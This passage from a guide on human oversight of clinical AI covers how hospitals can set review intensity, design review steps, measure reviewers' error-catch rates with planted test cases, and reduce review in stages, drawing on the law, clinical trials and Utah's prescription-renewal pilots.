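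The total rises to 11 if the software reports normal films without a radiologist. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a middle course for prostate MRI, in which the software rules out disease only in clear cases and sends uncertain ones to manual review. Staff can also send any scan to a radiologist, for example if the image is poor or doesn't seem to match the result, and they record the reason. The weakness is that the software would not flag a case it got wrong with high confidence. Until a hospital has strong local evidence that such mistakes are very rare, a radiologist should read the "normal" films too.

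**Prescription-renewal agent.** A new agent that handles any long-term medicine scores 11, so a physician should approve every renewal. Good local results would lower the evidence score from 3 to 1, but the total would still be 9. To justify lighter review, the hospital also has to change how it uses the agent. Restricting it to low-risk medicines lowers the severity score, and messaging patients two weeks later to ask about side effects makes errors more likely to be noticed. With all three changes the total is 7, and physicians can review only flagged and sampled cases.

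### Whether the reviewer can do the job

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* that a clinician's involvement is meaningful oversight only if four conditions hold. As Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes them, the clinician must understand the system, have enough time to check its output, be free to dispute its advice, and be able to step in and change what happens. Other papers appear to describe the same conditions in more academic terms. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, for example, calls them epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

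**Knowledge.** A nurse who answers sepsis alerts should know that only about one in seven is real and which kinds of patients the score tends to miss. A radiologist needs to know which findings the X-ray reader was built to detect, because the absence of a mark gives no information about other findings. According to *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a clinician overseeing an agent may also need to know what state it is in, what it has already done, what it will do next, and when it will stop or hand over. If the renewal agent's search of pharmacy records times out, a physician who sees only a proposed 90-day renewal and an "approve" button can't know that the agent failed to check for a newer dose.

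**Time.** The hours formula gives a first estimate. If the renewal agent handles 500 requests a day and a careful review takes two minutes, physicians need almost 17 hours a day to review them all. One physician working an eight-hour shift would have less than a minute per request.

**Authority.** A clinician may be free to reject the AI's advice but still be worse off for doing so, like the specialist in the thyroid example. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reported that in November 2026 the AMA's delegates voted to seek laws protecting physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. A hospital can't grant legal immunity, but it can stop requiring a longer explanation for rejecting the advice than for accepting it. It should also check that this rule covers nurses, who answer most of the sepsis alerts.

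**Ability to intervene.** The reviewer must be able to change what happens to the patient. A physician who reads renewals the day after the agent sent them may be too late, so the agent should hold flagged renewals until she has read them. Reviewers also need enough beds, appointments and colleagues to act on what they find. In Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Luis Taveras of Jefferson Health describes an AI product that searches a year of MRI scans for possible neurological conditions. It finds more patients than the team can handle, so a radiologist there who agrees with a flag may still be unable to help the patient.

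*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that an institution specify who reviews, when, with what information, and with what power to override or reverse a decision, and how the reviewer documents it. For most products this fits on one page, and a hospital that can't fill in that page has not yet arranged any oversight.

The four conditions come from an argument in a commentary, and meeting them does not guarantee that reviewers will catch most errors. In the diagnosis trial, flawed advice misled the AI-trained physicians even though they had more than ten minutes per case and were completely free to ignore it. Hospitals can more safely use the conditions to reject bad arrangements than to prove that one works. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and a hospital can only find that out by measuring.

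### When a condition fails

Suppose a clinic uses the visit-note drafter for 20 patients a day and sets aside 30 minutes for editing. At the 4.5 minutes per draft mentioned earlier, editing takes 90 minutes. The clinician knows the patients, may change anything in the note, and can correct it before signing, so the arrangement meets every requirement for review except having enough time.

*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which used newborn discharge as its test case, uses the term "oversight asymmetry" for this kind of mismatch, in which a clinician's responsibility and checking work outgrow the knowledge, time or institutional power she has. In the study's evidence, professionals stayed responsible for the final note after software took over the drafting. The information needed to check a discharge note was spread among bedside staff, the family, other departments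 and the records. If the clinician has to consult all of these sources, 4.5 minutes may not be enough.

The clinic can add time for editing. Dropping three 20-minute appointments would free an hour, giving the clinician 90 minutes to edit the remaining 17 notes, which need about 77. If she used to spend more than 4.5 minutes writing each note by hand, she already has the time, as long as the clinic doesn't fill it with extra patients.

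The clinic can limit what it uses the software for. Thirty minutes is enough to edit six drafts properly, so the clinician could use the software for six straightforward visits and write the other notes herself. The clinic could also have the software draft only the patient's history and take the medicine list directly from the prescribing record, which would leave less to check.

A hospital can instead refuse the product, which makes more sense when the missing condition is hard to supply. For example, a small hospital might want the X-ray reader to report normal films overnight, with a junior doctor as the reviewer. He has time, may overrule the software and can stop the report, but he can't reliably tell whether a film is normal. The hospital could pay a remote radiologist to read the films, or use the software only to reorder the queue for the morning. If it can't afford the radiologist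 and reordering the queue isn't worth the price of the software, it should not buy the product.

A shortage of time alone does not justify moving from reviewing every output to reviewing a sample. The note drafter still scores 9 in a busy clinic. If managers switch to sampling without better evidence or a safer use of the product, they are accepting more risk and should record that decision.

Some shortages appear only after launch. *From model failure to system harm* recommends deciding in advance how to respond. The hospital can change the alert threshold, redesign the workflow, add capacity, narrow the group of patients or withdraw the product. For instance, it might agree to raise the sepsis score's threshold if nurses leave half of the alerts unanswered for more than 15 minutes.

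### What the law requires

Legal duties differ among the four products. BMJ Future Health (2026) points out that hospitals often develop emergency-department risk scores themselves, outside regulation, while radiology AI counts as medical device software. Generative AI in primary care is often a general-purpose product that no device regulator has examined.

**European Union.** The AI Act divides oversight between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, here the hospital. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. Human oversight must aim to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić). The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output,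 and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2, 2028, because a 2026 amendment postponed them by a year. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies, but according to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, it does not specifically require human oversight and only calls for safety mechanisms that could imply a way to override the software.

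Three of van de Sande's conditions have a clear counterpart in the two articles. Article 26 mentions competence, training and authority, and Article 14 provides for the means to intervene. Neither article mentions time. The term "support" in Article 26 could include it, but a hospital could assign a trained physician with full authority 500 renewals a shift and argue that it had complied. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that the physician must catch.

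**United States.** Federal law addresses human review indirectly. Software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device, and so is not subject to FDA device regulation, if it meets several criteria. One is that a clinician can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency applies these criteria. The chest X-ray reader can't qualify because software that analyzes medical images is excluded, even if its output includes a clear explanation. A sepsis score might qualify, depending partly on whether a clinician can see and understand what produced the alert.

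The test concerns whether the software makes review possible, and does not require a hospital to have anyone carry it out. Being able to see the basis of a recommendation also gives only limited protection, as the citations in the dermatology experiment showed.

Some states reserve particular decisions for clinicians. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each claim or advance request for treatment before a health insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes the kind of review such a law is meant to prevent, in which reviewers at a large insurer may approve AI recommendations in batches while the system records a name and a time. The article comes from CureIS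 Healthcare, which sells software to insurers, but the problem is real, because the same log entry could follow ten minutes of thought or none. Utah has a stricter rule that ordinarily bans software from renewing prescriptions, though the state waived it for its pilots.

Arizona's duty to use independent judgment comes closest to requiring an effective reviewer, but it is hard to audit whether a reviewer has used that judgment. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of studies, argues more generally that a required signature documents a checkpoint but doesn't show that the signer had any real control. A hospital that meets the legal minimum may therefore still fail the four-condition test.

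State rules may not last. In November 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the largest public insurance programs, published a non-binding plan for AI in medicine. CMS wants to start with low-risk uses and replace state-by-state regulation with a national standard, according to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*.

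### Does a person need to see every output?

The AMA has given more than one answer. According to the AMA, its delegates adopted a policy in June 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". In August its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". But the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), published the same month, gives physicians the job of helping to define "where human oversight remains essential", which implies that it is not essential everywhere.

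The AMA's framework for AI agents, released on October 13, goes further. Its central principle, quoted in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under the framework, clinicians first identify what the agent does, for which patients and where. They then examine the evidence that it can do the job and what happens if it fails, with more scrutiny where failure would be worse. Next they define what it may do and what oversight it needs. Finally, they assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. They regularly review the evidence and the agent's authority as results come in.

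This framework is compatible with the scoring procedure, and the renewal agent shows how much it differs from a flat rule. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March sought model legislation declaring that AI will not be used as a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician". Such a law would bar the agent from ever renewing a prescription on its own, while the October framework could allow it to renew some if the evidence supported it. The accountability step also helps the overloaded reviewer, since a physician who had no real chance to prevent an error should carry less of the blame. However, the framework is not binding, and Kallur's account of it includes no threshold for how much evidence is needed for a given level of authority.

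Hospital leaders start with how much review their staff can do. Michael Pfeffer, Stanford Health Care's chief information officer, told a conference in April that keeping a human in the loop is not feasible, or even necessary, in every instance. He said physicians are not going to check every summary and citation, but a clinician still has to act when AI detects that a patient is deteriorating. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine said of relying on reviewers for safety that "we humans are terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that there aren't enough humans to do it. Both remarks appear in Becker's Hospital Review.

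In a *JAMA* opinion piece that August, former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and his coauthors went further than either position, arguing that AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians with AI on tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatments. They expect it to be ready for some real-world work by 2030. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, two of the coauthors have a stake in the answer, since Neal Khosla runs an AI health company and Vinod Khosla founded a venture capital firm. The AMA, which represents physicians, has an interest on the other side.

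Pfeffer and Adusumalli are right that hospitals can't review everything, as the 9,600 daily sepsis scores show. But a shortage of reviewers isn't evidence that unreviewed outputs are safe, and it is as good a reason to buy less AI as to review less of its output. The October framework is better because it requires a hospital to show that a product works before removing the reviewer. Since the evidence on how many errors reviewers catch is weak, anyone who wants to keep a reviewer should likewise have to show that the reviewer catches errors.

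## Designing a review step that catches errors

How many errors a reviewer catches depends partly on how the hospital or vendor sets up the review. The hospital or vendor decides whether she forms her own opinion before seeing the AI's, which cases she reviews, what appears on her screen, how much work it takes to disagree with the AI, and who helps when she is unsure. Researchers have tested few of these choices in live care, so a hospital has to measure for itself how many errors its reviewers catch.

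### Who judges first

A clinician can commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, get the AI's suggestions while working through the case, or start from the AI's finished output. Committing first ought to protect against automation bias, because she has her own answer to compare with the AI's.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a customized GPT-4 either at the start of a written case or after giving their own answers. Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting it. The three-point gap could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), although the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored nearly 90%, so following it was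 usually wise. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which order catches more mistakes.

The study revealed a problem with asking the AI second. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. GPT-4 had instructions to analyze the case independently, but in a sample of these cases it listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them.

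A model that sees a clinician's reasoning can repeat her errors. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett et al., 2026) tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 published cases. When the models also received a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, they included that diagnosis less often than they had on their own, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 variants. Expert reasoning helped every model, but a clinician who wants a second opinion can't know in advance whether her reasoning will help or mislead the model. The software should therefore produce its answer before it receives hers, and hide that answer until she has entered her own.

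Suggestions can also arrive during the consultation, as they did in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. They can prompt a useful question while the patient is still there, but they may reach the physician before she has formed a view. The study reported a sign of overreliance.

Alternatively, the AI can check the clinician's work. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses software called AI Consult, which reads the record each time a clinician finishes a field such as diagnosis or medication. It shows a green tick if it finds nothing wrong, a yellow bell that the clinician may ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic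 errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, co-wrote the study.

A later randomized trial at the same chain, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. Experts rated the records of clinicians with AI Consult more highly, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients. After adjustment, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favored the tool but neither showed nor ruled out a benefit to patients.

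Penda also learned that a check can come too late. When it tried running the AI only as patients left for the laboratory or pharmacy, clinicians had often already explained the plan and felt awkward about reversing it. In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

A clinic that uses a drafting tool could ask the physician to read the patient's message and mark it urgent or routine before the draft appears. Asking for a full answer first would require the physician to write the text, which defeats the tool's purpose. Marking the message would take a few seconds and might have helped the 15 physicians who missed the child's diabetic ketoacidosis, though this is a guess.

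### When the clinician and the AI make the same mistake

Review helps only where the human and the model fail on different cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, want hospitals to measure this before adopting a product. Clinicians diagnose a set of cases without the AI, the AI gets the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference answer. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

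| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

If an AI product is wrong on 75 of 1,000 cases, and the clinician reviewing its answers would have got 60 of those 75 right herself, she has a good chance of catching those 60 errors. Her catch rate can't be expected to go much above 80%. A rival product might also be wrong on 75 cases, but with 60 of them being cases the clinician would get wrong too. Both products are 92.5% accurate, yet she is likely to catch at most 15 of the rival's 75 errors, or 20%. These limits are rough. She might spot an absurd answer to a case she couldn't solve, but automation bias will probably keep her catch rate below the limit.

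If the clinician and the AI made errors independently, both would be wrong on about seven of the 1,000 cases (9.5% × 7.5%). In the example, both are wrong on 15. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a product if shared errors exceed, say, 1.2 times the number expected by chance, but that rule would be very hard to use. By their calculation, a clinician and AI whose errors were independent would pass in only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. Few hospitals could pay experts to settle the right answer in 20,000 cases. A smaller audit is still worth doing, because it may show that the shared errors cluster in one kind of patient, whom the hospital can then exclude.

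Clinicians and AI are likely to make some of the same errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a mammography study in which the cancers that were hard for radiologists were also hard for AI. They also cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. That suggests a person is a better check on a model than a second model is. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has published this kind of table for clinicians and a language model using a hospital's own cases.

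### Which cases to flag

Checking everything is slow and tedious. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded exam answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and they found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline answers and the AI's known weaknesses. Although the study didn't involve medicine, a physician with a full inbox has much the same problem.

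The software can choose which cases a person reviews by flagging those it is uncertain about. *AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) describes a system that estimates its own uncertainty, checks whether its answer fits the context, and passes doubtful cases to a person. Roy has not yet tested it on clinical cases. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar proposed something similar for X-rays. The AI would read the cases it is confident about and radiologists would read the rest, seeing the AI's assessment only when they were unsure. His team had found that radiologists performed worse when given uncertain AI advice.

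Both designs fail when the model is confidently wrong, because nothing flags the error. Running the model several times and checking for inconsistent answers catches some of these errors. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times with harmful suggestions in the clinician's reasoning. On average, the models repeated potentially fatal suggestions 32.1% of the time, but only 5.3% of such suggestions appeared in more than half of the runs. For suggestions that could cause moderate harm, the figures were 54.6% and 23.0%. A filter that kept only what the model recommended in most runs would therefore still miss almost a quarter of the moderately harmful suggestions.

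A hospital should flag some cases for review however confident the model is. Amoei and colleagues suggest flagging rare, atypical and urgent presentations, as well as citations that don't support the text. For patient messages, a clinic might also flag any draft that mentions a dose and any message about chest pain or a young child. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of unflagged cases, which is the only routine way to find out what the flags miss.

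A review step can also disrupt clinicians' work by raising too many alerts. Penda's early red alerts fired whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how clinicians worked too drastically, so Penda relaxed the threshold and kept red alerts for gaps such as missing vital signs. Testers also found that acknowledging one alert could trigger another check, which sometimes trapped clinicians in a loop of pop-ups.

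### A staffing example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI drafts 300 replies a day and ten of them contain an error. If reviewers read every draft for 45 seconds, they take 3.75 hours and catch 40% of the errors. Now suppose the software flags 60 drafts that contain seven of the ten errors, and reviewers read only those, for three minutes each. This takes three hours, and if they catch 80% of the errors in the flagged drafts, they catch 56% of all errors.

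| What reviewers read | Hours per day | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 drafts, 45 seconds each | 3.75 | 40% |
| The 60 flagged drafts, three minutes each | 3 | 56% |
| The 60 flagged drafts for three minutes, the other 240 for 45 seconds | 6 | 68% |

Reviewers catch more errors here by reading only the 60 flagged drafts, but only because those drafts contain most of the errors. If they contained half, reviewers would catch 40% of all errors, the same as if they read every draft quickly. If the software picked drafts no better than chance, the 60 would contain 20% of the errors and reviewers would catch 16%.

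The hospital can check the flags by using the 45 minutes it saves to read 15 unflagged drafts carefully. The 240 unflagged drafts contain three errors, so the daily sample will include one roughly every five days. It would take months to learn whether the flagged drafts contain 70% of the errors, and reviewers should keep reading everything until then.

Even if the flags work, 240 patients a day would get a reply that nobody had read. That may be acceptable if the three errors among those replies are misspellings, but if one of them could be a missed blood clot, the hospital should pay for the six-hour arrangement or stop using the tool for messages about symptoms.

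### What to show the reviewer

People defer to software more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The simplest remedy is to put the evidence next to the output. A physician approving a prescription renewal should see the current dose, the latest relevant laboratory result and the time of the last successful pharmacy search without opening another window.

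The experiments with image-based explanations and citations suggested that an explanation written by the AI is a poor substitute. In *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) describe mixed results from attempts to reduce overreliance in general, and argue that some increased it by implying that the AI was better suited to the task than it was. *SimClinician* (2025) cites evidence that clinicians' override rates change with whether advice sounds assertive or cautious, and whether it is given as a verdict or a probability.

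A warning attached to particular outputs may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial posted as a preprint in June 2026. Their earlier trial had shown that flawed advice could mislead physicians trained to use AI. In the new trial, 72 physicians with such training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

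The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a nudge that gave ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a color-coded confidence rating for each recommendation. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The rating came from three models, which the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences lists as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. The light turned red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

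This is a promising result for a simple intervention, but much remains untested in live care. Half of the recommendations were wrong, which makes a warning light look more useful than it would if errors were rarer. If a light turns red for 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of sound ones, 89% of red lights are justified when half of the outputs are wrong. When 2% of outputs are wrong, only 14% of red lights are justified, and clinicians may learn to ignore them. The trial used a single session of about 75 minutes, so it couldn't show whether that happens.

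The models were also rating errors that people had planted. They may be worse at spotting errors that models make, particularly if all three tend to make the same ones. Because every physician in the nudge group saw both the benchmark figure and the colors, the trial can't separate their effects. The score combined several parts of diagnostic reasoning and doesn't give a catch rate. The trial involved no patients.

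### Accepting and overriding

Overriding an output should take no more clicks or typing than accepting it. If the hospital wants reviewers to give reasons, it can offer a short list for both choices. The screen also needs an "I'm not sure" option, since an unsure reviewer with only two buttons will have to guess.

Offering alternatives may make it easier to change course. Medical Economics (2025) reported an experiment, not involving AI, in which physicians reviewed a treatment plan and saw either one suitable replacement drug or several. Those who saw several were more likely to switch away from the existing plan. An override screen could list two or three reasonable options instead of showing a blank box.

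Making the AI's advice hard to ignore does not ensure that clinicians follow it, even when it is good. Clinicians at Penda must acknowledge red pop-ups but still decide what to do. In Agweyu's trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. These clinicians seem to have been too skeptical or too busy to act, and a more prominent pop-up would not necessarily fix either problem.

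Telling people to stop and think doesn't reliably help either. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial of medical students in which "cognitive forcing", strategies for questioning one's own first impression, did not reduce diagnostic errors. An extra step before accepting the AI's output is easier to justify when it makes the reviewer look at a particular fact. For example, the system could require a physician renewing a blood thinner to enter the patient's latest kidney result.

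### Who takes escalated cases

A flag is useless if it goes to someone who can't resolve it. Gaube and colleagues describe an example in which AI looks for bleeding in head CT scans, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift. The hospital has to give both people time for this and a way to reach the radiologists who use the software every day.

When the clinician and the AI disagree, Amoei and colleagues propose sending the case to an independent second clinician. If one side always prevailed, there would be little reason to keep getting a separate opinion from the other. To keep the review independent, the second clinician could see both answers without knowing which came from the AI.

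Having a second clinician review every disagreement between the first clinician and the AI takes a lot of time. In the 1,000-case example, there are at least 140 disagreements, which would take the second clinician almost 12 hours at five minutes each. A hospital may have to reserve the second review for disagreements that would change treatment.

The hospital should also decide what happens when nobody responds. A prescription renewal can usually wait until morning if the patient has tablets left, but an unanswered alert for suspected sepsis should pass to a named backup within minutes.

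### Measuring the catch rate with planted cases

A hospital can measure a reviewer's catch rate by mixing test cases with known errors into their ordinary work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a similar test in radiology, done before the current generation of AI. The researchers added 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the screening work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing a test case.

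In one study, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in a set of 100 mammograms when cancer was rare among the cases they read. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a test session, where half of the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The laboratory experiments on AI errors could not show whether reviewers do better or worse when errors are rare. This study suggests that they do worse, but it tested the detection of cancer rather than of AI mistakes, and the two settings differed in more than how common cancer was.

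No patient was at risk, because the researchers gave every test case a fictitious name and number and kept it out of the official reports. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal result learned at that point that the case was a test.

A clinic testing its message reviewers can copy this design. It should use invented patients and never put an error into a real patient's draft, because a missed error would reach that patient. The "send" button on a test draft must not send anything, and someone should confirm this before the first test. When a clinic tests a renewal agent, the test account must likewise be unable to send anything to the pharmacy.

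The planted errors should resemble those the clinic has found in its own messages, and the clinic should count omissions separately. Some test drafts should contain no errors, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. Staff should know that tests will appear but not when, and should see the correct answer as soon as they have decided on a draft. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers will focus on working out which patients are fake.

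Planting two errors a week among 1,500 drafts would barely change how often reviewers see an error, and would produce about 100 tests a year. If reviewers caught 60 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 50% to 69%. That is precise enough to tell a useful review from a token one, but ten reviewers would each see only about ten tests, too few to rank them.

Planted test cases measure reviewers' performance but may not improve it. In two laboratory experiments, Chen and Howe (2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*) found no convincing evidence that inserting test cases made readers better at telling tumors from normal tissue than ordinary double reading did.

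Planted cases are also unsuitable for some products. A fake sepsis alert could pull a nurse away from a patient who is really deteriorating, so a hospital should run that test as a simulation and assume the result overstates real performance. Another method is to have a second clinician assess the same real patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did this at two Nigerian clinics in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* On-site physicians examined and treated the patients themselves, and gave blinded assessments of the care plans health workers wrote before and after AI feedback. This costs far more than planting cases, but it measures real errors.

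### Signs that review is failing

Between tests, the hospital can look for warning signs in the software's logs.

A 150-word draft reply takes about 36 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. If reviewers typically approve one six seconds after opening it, they have not read it, let alone compared it with the record.

**Override rates near zero.** A very low rate may just mean that the product is good, so the hospital needs an error rate from an independent sample to interpret it. If every catch counts as an override, then

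catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If 2% of drafts are wrong and reviewers override (change or reject) 0.2% of all drafts, they catch at most 10% of the errors. They catch fewer if some of the drafts they overrode were correct. A control chart can show when the override rate shifts.

Forty approvals in the last minute of a shift suggest that the reviewer approved drafts without reading them. But she may have read them earlier and approved them together, so the log should record when she opened each draft as well as when she approved it. The hospital can also remove the "approve all" button.

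A fall in AI warnings can be hard to interpret. At Penda, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the first study. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians had improved their own practice, but clinicians may also have learned what to type to avoid a pop-up.

Managers should not turn these signs into targets. A reviewer who has to spend at least 45 seconds on each draft can leave it open while she does something else. When these signs appear in the logs, managers should first compare the number of cases with the hours available, then ask the reviewers what they are skipping.

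## Reducing human review in stages

Once a hospital has measured how many errors a product makes and how many of them reviewers catch, it can use a staged release to find out gradually whether the product still needs that much review. At first, a clinician approves every output before it takes effect. Next, outputs take effect without prior approval, and a clinician reviews every case soon afterward. In the last stage, clinicians review only a sample, plus any case that the software, a pharmacist or the patient flags.

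The middle stage saves physicians almost no time. The 500 daily renewals in the earlier example still take nearly 17 hours to review, whether a physician reads them before or after the agent sends them. But patients no longer wait for approval, and the hospital sees how the product performs when nobody corrects its output first. The risk is that errors can reach patients before anyone notices.

Before the first patient uses the product, the hospital should write down the conditions for each move between stages. These conditions should state how many cases reviewers must check, how many errors of each kind are acceptable, who decides, and what triggers a return to full review. Managers who set the conditions after seeing the results can easily explain away a bad week. Returning to full review also takes staff, and if the reviewing physicians have moved on to other work, the hospital can't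 find 17 hours of physician time for review by the next morning. It needs a fallback, such as sending every renewal to the patient's usual doctor while it investigates.

### The stages in Utah

Utah publishes its agreements with AI companies, so outsiders can read the conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the prescription renewal service opened in January 2026. The state has since approved other pilots, including Legion Health's for psychiatric medicines and Nolla Health's for first-time acne prescriptions.

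| Pilot | Physician approves before the AI acts | Physician reviews every case afterward | Physician reviews a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients (since changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group) | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients | Weekly sample |

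Accounts of Doctronic's first phase differ because the state changed the rule. The signed agreement defines the phase by number of patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the old rule as 250 prescriptions in total and says that each medication group must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance. The state must still approve the move.

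The new rule is safer because, under a single total, Doctronic could have reached 250 mostly on blood-pressure tablets and then started renewing blood thinners without prior approval, even if only a few blood-thinner renewals had been reviewed. One drawback of counting prescriptions is that a patient taking two blood-pressure drugs can count twice. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine.

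Under the agreement, physicians review every decision in the second phase, although Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check 10% of cases. In the third phase, Doctronic must also analyze escalated cases every quarter and review the system's overall performance and clinical outcomes once a year.

Doctronic's agreement lists the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no passing mark. For Legion, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy briefing. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Legion's software must also hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

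The table's figures for Nolla come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), which also reports that physicians will review the 500 patients' prescriptions daily. HealthDay instead described weekly reviews for the 400 patients after the first 100, followed by monthly checks. The state's FAQ also describes weekly reviews followed by monthly samples. The two articles' patient numbers would match if the 500 included the first 100.

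The FAQ sets stricter conditions for pilots that start new treatments. Two independent Utah physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the company needs at least 95% agreement between the physicians and the AI and no missed *hard stops*, which are conditions, such as pregnancy, that must make the software halt. A severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns the pilot to review of every case. The company must report the event within 24 hours.

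The hard-stop rule is more useful than the agreement rate. Physicians and the AI could agree on 95 of 100 acne prescriptions while the other five included a retinoid cream for a pregnant patient. That prescription would count the same in the agreement rate as a disagreement over which of two similar gels to use.

### Doctronic's first five months

Utah published five months of results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new lab work.

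| What the AI did | Requests | What the reviewing physician thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | Agreed with 655 (91%), wanted more information on 65 |
| Passed the request to a physician | 280 | Agreed with 193 (69%), thought 87 were overly cautious |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Their judgments may still be right, but the company needs high agreement rates to advance to the next stage. The sample was also small, as Fierce Healthcare points out. The state has since started an independent review.

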